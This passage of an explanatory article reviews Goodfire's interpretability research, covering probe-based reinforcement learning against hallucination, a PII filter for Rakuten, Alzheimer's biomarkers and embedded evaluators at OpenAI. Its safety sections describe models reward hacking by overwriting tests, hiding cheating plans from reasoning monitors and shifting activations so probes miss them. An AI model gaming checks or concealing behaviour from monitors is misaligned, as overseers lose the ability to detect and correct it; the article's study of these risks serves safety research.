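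A simpler option would be to ask Gemma to grade its own revisions in writing. The team tested this by drawing 256 revisions per error from untrained Gemma and choosing among them using either the probes or Gemma's written scores. The probes' choices resolved about 34 per cent of the caught errors, compared with about 22 per cent for the written scores. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written scores made the model hallucinate more. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correction data barely helped. So the activations seem to contain a usable judgement that the model can't put into words, which may be the most interesting result in the paper.

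One weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes will have learned the mistake and the evaluation will count it as a success. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand during the project, which makes a gross error unlikely, but nobody has yet published a grading of these answers by a different model or by human experts.

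### Why many researchers warn against this

The main objection to RLFR is that a model trained against a detector could learn to evade it, whatever behaviour the detector targets. Interpretability matters for safety because it might reveal a problem that doesn't show in a model's outputs. Training a model to score well on a detector favours any change that improves the score, including one that keeps the behaviour in a form the detector misses. The developers would then have a model that still misbehaves and a detector that reports nothing wrong, which is worse than having no detector.

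Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, raised this with Balsam and McGrath, using an example from OpenAI. Researchers there penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on its task. Cheating fell at first but then came back, and the plans no longer appeared in the reasoning. Labenz mentioned that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

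Similar things happen with probes. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) reports that training models against deception detectors in a realistic coding task could produce either honesty or concealment, depending on the set-up. In his essay for Goodfire, McGrath accepts that naive versions of the method "suffer from exactly this problem", but he disputes that every version does.

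### What the frozen copy prevents

Goodfire's main defence is the frozen copy, and a little calculus shows what it does. Suppose that a model with weights θ writes text *y* in reply to prompt *x*, that a probe gives the text a score *z* for some unwanted behaviour, and that ρ(*z*) is the penalty. In a simplified form of the equation that Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give in a later Goodfire paper, the gradient of the expected penalty is

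$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho(z)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\rho'(z)\,\nabla_\theta z\big]$$

The term containing log π changes which texts the model writes. The term containing ∇*z* changes the activations behind a given text, so the score can improve while the text stays just as false. McGrath describes the activations as simply skewing around the probe. If *z* comes from a frozen copy of the model, it depends on the text but not on the weights being trained, so ∇*z* is zero and the score can't improve this way.

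Developers could instead run the probe on the live model and block the gradient from passing through it. This also removes the ∇*z* term, but the activations still change with the weights, so evasion remains possible. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports such evasion in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The researchers gave the model programming problems that it could cheat on by overwriting the tests, and penalised it when a probe on the live model detected cheating. Most runs still ended in cheating. The model first found kinds of cheating that the probe had never detected, and later its activations shifted so that the probe detected even less.

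The frozen copy blocks the shift in activations, but it can't stop a model from finding text that the probe misjudges. RLFR's probes do misjudge some text, and the paper shows one failed correction that received a reward of 0.785. McGrath says that his team never saw training exploit such errors. When they pushed the model too hard, it became incoherent first, and they stopped. He also thinks it implausible that a model could learn to write falsehoods that satisfy both the probe and a stronger model with web search. That is a good argument about deliberate-looking evasion, but it doesn't cover mistakes that the probe inherited from Gemini. Because the team stopped when the model became incoherent, the experiment also doesn't show what a more capable model would do under more pressure. Prasad and colleagues concede that further optimisation might change the outcome.

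Wong and colleagues also ran a test much closer to Goodfire's. They had Qwen3-4B write short biographies and rewarded it for detail as well as accuracy, so it could score well by inventing facts. A simple penalty on answers that a probe flagged as false made no difference. An improved version, which discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them, reduced invented facts by only 9 percentage points, while using a strong language model as the judge reduced them by 86. The probe had caught 68 per cent of false answers in its training data but only about 30 per cent of those that emerged during RL.

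This experiment differed from RLFR in enough ways that it isn't a failed replication. It used a smaller model, and its probe read the live model and was trained on data from other tasks. The most important difference may be that the training rewarded hallucination. Balsam had suggested on the podcast that competing incentives like this might change the result, and McGrath agreed that testing this would be a good experiment. Real post-training has many such incentives because people tend to prefer confident answers. The biography result is therefore a fair reason to doubt that RLFR's success would carry over unchanged.

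Other results are more favorable to the frozen copy. Fel and colleagues used RL to make a model less harmful, and compared rewards from a frozen copy with rewards from probes that they kept updating during training. The frozen copy produced models that were less harmful at the same level of usefulness and easier to monitor. A paper from another group, *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), describes a reward from a frozen critic as effective against hallucination in systems that look up documents before answering. The critic reads signals from attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens.

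An internal signal can be a bad target even without training. The 2026 robotics paper *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes SAE features in Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The features tracked the task and its stages, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers then generated several candidate movements at each step and had the robot carry out the one with the best feature score. The scores rose a lot, but the robot succeeded in one of four trials, no better than when the choice was random. The unmodified model succeeded in all four. Four trials are very few, and the test involved no training, so it can't show a model learning evasion. It does show that a feature can accompany success without being useful to maximise. RLFR's reward probes were better justified as targets, because the team trained them on verdicts about whether a revision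 had worked.

### Whether the probes still work afterwards

Goodfire's other evidence is that the probes still work on the trained model. The team used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 revisions, based on activations from either the frozen copy or the trained model itself. The chosen revisions resolved about 55 per cent of caught errors in both cases. With no revisions in the text, the monitoring probes caught about 62 per cent of untrained Gemma's false claims and 61 per cent of the trained model's.

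McGrath said that this result surprised him. It means that 360 updates did not noticeably damage these probes. But the experiment covered one concept in one mid-sized model, and Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point".

Fel and colleagues extended the test to image classifiers, flattery and cheating as well as harmfulness. They found that the original probe stays largely reliable when no gradient flows through its score. When they let the gradient through in the cheating experiment, the model cheated less, but the original probe became much worse at detecting cheating. A new probe of the same simple kind, trained on the altered model, could detect it again. These results are in tension with those of Wong and colleagues, whose probe became less reliable even though no gradient passed through it. The strength of the penalty may partly explain the difference, because Wong and colleagues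 found more drift where the probe contributed more of the reward.

A probe can fail even when the information is still in the model, so Fel and colleagues propose first reusing the old probe, then fitting a new linear one, then a nonlinear one, then trying another layer, and finally having a separate model read the inputs or outputs. In an experiment on bird photographs, they applied a standard method for erasing a concept to the middle of an image model, to stop it from using the background to classify the bird. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the old probe then scored 0.44 at detecting the background, a new linear probe scored 0.59, and a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. The model still had the information, and two layers later simple probes could read it again.

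Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour. Gemini can supply them for hallucinations, but nobody has a reliable source of labels for a hidden aim, which is the case where a safety team would most need to trust the old probe.

### Training with some tools and testing with others

In his essay, McGrath suggests addressing this by using fast methods such as SAEs to guide training and reserving slower, more thorough ones for a final examination. The slower methods could include language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that investigate a model over many hours. Because the model would not be trained directly against these tools, they could catch what the faster ones miss.

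McGrath calls this hypothetical and acknowledges its main weakness, which is that the most successful interpretability tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts. If training pushed a computation into a form that breaks that assumption, the tools held back for testing could fail along with those used in training. He is more hopeful about the question-answering models, because they can recognise a wider range of patterns.

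Wong and colleagues have some evidence that the worry is justified, though it comes from language models acting as judges, not from interpretability tools. Training against one judge reduced its accuracy at spotting cheating by 43 per cent. The accuracy of three other judges, which had played no part in the training, fell by 30 to 34 per cent. Keeping a tool out of training evidently doesn't make it independent, so a developer would have to show that the reserved tools fail in different ways. Goodfire has not yet published such a test.

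On the podcast, McGrath said that nobody should use these methods on a frontier model yet, because some laboratories plan to rely on interpretability as their final check and he does not want to undermine it. He would first want auditing games, in which investigators try to find a flaw that someone has deliberately planted in a model, to show that the training does not make such flaws harder to find. Balsam advised against using the methods to make a model less deceptive, and said that developers might never be justified in doing so.

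## Uses in products, biology and OpenAI's training runs

McGrath's warning about frontier models applies to training on internal signals. Most of Goodfire's work for other organisations has only involved reading those signals, which carries less risk. That work is the best evidence so far of whether the research is useful outside Goodfire.

### Filtering personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, runs AI agents that customers write to in English and Japanese. Some messages contain names, home addresses, phone numbers or email addresses, and Rakuten wanted a filter to remove these before further processing. The filter had to be cheap enough to run on every message and miss very little. Training it on real messages would have meant using the private data it was supposed to protect. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, from October 2025, describes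 how the two companies instead trained it on messages written by a language model.

They ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B, which works alongside the agent's main model and writes no replies. At layer 12 they recorded the activations *x* for each token. An SAE turned these into the strengths *h* of 32,768 features and set all but the strongest to zero. A classifier then assigned the token to one of the four kinds of personal data, or to none:

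$$h = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x), \qquad p = \mathrm{clf}(h)$$

An ordinary probe skips the SAE and classifies *x* directly. Both kinds did worse on Rakuten's real messages than on the synthetic ones, but the SAE probe's performance dropped considerably less. This surprised the team, because earlier studies, including one from Google DeepMind, had mostly found that SAE probes were no better than ordinary ones and did worse on unfamiliar data. The SAE may have helped because many of the messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. It gave no advantage on English-only synthetic data, so a company with English-speaking customers might not see the same benefit.

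Goodfire also asked Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data through an ordinary written prompt. It compared the two approaches by F1, which combines precision *P* with recall *R*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The prompted model scored 51 per cent and the SAE probe on the same model scored 96 per cent. This resembles the hallucination experiment, in which probes assessed Gemma's corrections more accurately than Gemma's own written scores did. Larger models could match the probe when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much to run and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. Goodfire's customer page gives the figure for GPT-5 Mini as 15 times.

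The strongest competitor was DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that the team fine-tuned for the task. It matched the SAE probe when a detection had to cover exactly the right words, and beat it when covering half of them was enough. Goodfire accepts that some developers should fine-tune a small model instead. It argues that probes let a company add a detector for a new kind of data without retraining the existing ones, and inspect the features each detector relies on. Rakuten chose the SAE probes, and Goodfire describes this as the first known use of SAEs by a business to guard a language model.

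Rakuten's deployment shows that reading activations can do a routine job well and cheaply. It is weaker evidence that interpretability can make models reliable in Ho's sense, by tracing a failure to its cause and repairing it. The probes read the activations of a separate model as it processes a customer's message, so they can't detect or fix a fault in the agent itself. The Olmo study came closer to what Ho described because it traced bad habits to particular training examples.

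### Learning from a model that plays better than people

To learn from a model that outperforms experts, researchers have to find a pattern that the model relies on, put it in a form that people can use, and check that it still works without the model. Reading a feature's label isn't enough, because the concept may not have a name.

McGrath helped do this with chess before he co-founded Goodfire. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, McGrath and colleagues compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines it had considered. They looked for concepts, represented as directions in the network's activations, that scored higher along the preferred lines. They discarded any concept that a weaker version of the network couldn't learn from example positions, and any that human games already expressed well. Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based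 on the remaining concepts and studied AlphaZero's moves, and all four did better on new puzzles of the same kinds.

The study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. But the idea was easy to test in chess, because AlphaZero is demonstrably stronger than any person and a puzzle can be scored in minutes. Testing it in medicine is harder, because no model has been shown to outperform every doctor and answers take longer to check.

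### What the Alzheimer's model had noticed

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, a neuroscience company founded in 2022, built a 7-billion-parameter model called Pleiades to study them. The company trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token represents either a letter of the sequence or a methyl group, a chemical tag that helps control which genes a cell uses.

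Prima Mente trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had been diagnosed with the disease, and the two groups were similar in age and sex. The samples yielded more than 30 billion DNA fragments. The classifier used only fragments from regions where methylation differs between the relevant cell types, summarised them by region, and combined the summaries into one prediction per person. According to Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026), the classifier performed about as well as leading protein-based tests, but Prima Mente did not know which signals the classifier was using.

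Goodfire first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes accurately predicted a fragment's methylation and length, but were worse at predicting where in the genome it came from. A model can contain information without using it, so the team then trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. The team had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

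Fragment length has a biological meaning because DNA in a cell winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, which partly protect it from being cut. About 147 letters fit around the core of a spool, and the typical length including the connecting stretch is 167. Goodfire found that Pleiades arranges fragment lengths along a U-shaped curve, and argued from the curve's shape that the model gives special weight to these two lengths. This is the least convincing step, because one passage of the write-up describes the curve as bending least at 167 and another describes it as peaking there.

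The more important step was to test the idea without Pleiades. The team took seven simple measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments in a given size range, in each of 354 regions. That gave 2,478 candidates. They converted each person's values to ranks, to reduce differences between laboratory batches, and repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the 81 people. Eleven measures passed in at least 90 of the resamples. A logistic regression then combined a person's eleven ranks, *r*<sub>j</sub>, into a probability of disease:

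$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-b-\sum_{j=1}^{11} w_j r_j\big)}$$

Here the weights *w*<sub>j</sub> and the constant *b* come from the training data. Many of the chosen measures were counts of fragments too short to wrap fully around a nucleosome, which fits earlier findings on short fragments in disease.

Goodfire tested the formula on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA. The results below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen person without the disease, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

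| Information used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalizes to new patients better than the established markers. The estimates support this, but with 25 people the intervals overlap too much to confirm it. The lower end of the interval for fragment length alone is barely better than chance. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on a set of Parkinson's patients, which suggests that it isn't detecting brain disease in general.

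### What a clinical test would still need

Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability can show what a model relies on, but not whether that reflects the disease or how the data was collected. For example, sample handling can change fragment length, because white blood cells can burst and add longer pieces of DNA if blood waits too long before processing. Resampling the same 81 people wouldn't reveal this. The second cohort is a better check because it differed in age, method of diagnosis and handling. But OPTIMA is the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing, so both cohorts come from the same university and provide little evidence about patients elsewhere.

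Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* reports that the markers are undergoing experimental validation and that a publication is planned. Before doctors could use the markers, researchers would need to fix the formula and its cut-off, then test them on a much larger and more varied group. They would have to show that the markers add information beyond existing blood tests for proteins such as p-tau217, preferably in people whose symptoms have just begun. They would also need laboratory experiments to explain why the disease changes the fragments.

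Pleiades itself is further along. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that it is part of a live clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. Success in that study would support Prima Mente's full model but wouldn't validate the eleven-measure formula, which is the part that people can understand.

### Whether it was a first

In its Series B announcement, Goodfire called the Alzheimer's work the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. In 2023, James Collins's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained neural networks to predict which compounds kill bacteria, worked out which chemical substructures drove the predictions, and used those substructures to find a new structural class of antibiotics. Compounds from that class worked against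 a drug-resistant infection in mice, a kind of test that the Alzheimer's markers have not passed. The group built its networks for a single task, so Goodfire's claim to be first may still hold for foundation models specifically.

Calling the result "major" is also premature, because it comes from 25 test subjects. Cancer researchers had been using fragment length in diagnosis since at least 2019, so the new part was applying it systematically to Alzheimer's. Goodfire's more modest description of its contribution, as a way to choose which hypotheses to test, is easier to defend. Prima Mente had thousands of candidate signals and limited laboratory time, and the analysis showed which ones to examine first.

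McGrath's larger hope is what he calls scientific abundance. Scientific models learn from far more data than people can study, and he expects interpretability to turn what they learn into many discoveries that people can understand and use. In February 2026 he promised a separate essay on the idea, but it was not among the posts on Goodfire's website in April. The Alzheimer's work supports a narrower version of it. Interpretability produced a plausible hypothesis fairly quickly, but confirming it still takes patients, laboratories and time. If those remain scarce, most of the hypotheses produced this way will go unconfirmed.

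### Goodfire inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements for Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce to place staff inside the company. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use its platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses.

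Depending on what each assessment requires, the four groups can get access to model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, and can talk with staff. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication timing.

The other groups' assignments look more like audits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo will publish two reports and may explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's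 alignment tests, with conclusions for both the company and the public. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities.

Even these audits have drawn criticism. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". But in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By early December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed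 the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo could not reach a definite answer. Limits on talking to employees probably matter less to Goodfire, which mainly needs checkpoints and data, although employees could still tell it which parts of a run worried them.

### A supplier as a check on its customer

OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. The price would have been at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.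 Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell.

Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like "contract work", and he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. His description seems right, because Goodfire's job is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, and its findings go to them first. The work is useful, but it gives Goodfire commercial reasons to keep OpenAI satisfied, even if the pilot brings in little money. OpenAI is a possible long-term customer for Goodfire's platform and has already been a possible buyer. Goodfire also has an investment from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which creates a conflict of interest in the other direction.

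None of this means that Goodfire would hide a serious problem. It turned down more than $5 billion, which is some evidence that it values its independence, though it may also have expected to be worth more later. But outsiders would find it hard to tell if it were hiding something. OpenAI presents all four groups as independent evaluators, so readers could easily give a reassuring report from Goodfire the same weight as one from Apollo or METR. The report would deserve that weight only if Goodfire had similar rights to publish bad news and to explain what it could not examine.

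### Whether better control speeds up capabilities

A second worry is that Goodfire's tools could work and still make AI more dangerous overall. A tool that shows why a training run went wrong can help developers fix poor coding performance as well as deception. RLFR was meant to make a model more truthful, which also makes it a better product. OpenAI's stated purpose for the collaboration includes debugging, and debugging a large training run can't be limited to changes that improve safety.

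McGrath has said that Goodfire is not trying to build general superintelligence. A company with that aim would have more reason to put capabilities first. Goodfire's work could still speed up capabilities, because OpenAI is trying to build much more capable general systems and will decide how to use what it learns. For now the acceleration is probably modest, because Goodfire is much better at predicting what a model will learn than at changing it. The concern would grow if Goodfire's repairs began to work as well as its predictions.

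The case for working inside OpenAI anyway is that some problems may appear only in the largest models, and outsiders can't study how those models develop. The Olmo study depended on Ai2's open releases, and OpenAI makes no comparable ones. Someone who sees a model during training can also raise a problem before OpenAI finishes the model, announces it and builds products on it. If researchers stayed away, OpenAI would still train stronger models, but with fewer people who can see what those models are learning.

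That argument is strongest for monitoring. If Goodfire's researchers inspect a run and warn OpenAI about what they find, they are still following McGrath's advice that nobody should yet train a frontier model against its own internal signals. "Alignment", the last item in the stated purpose, could mean either monitoring or that kind of training.
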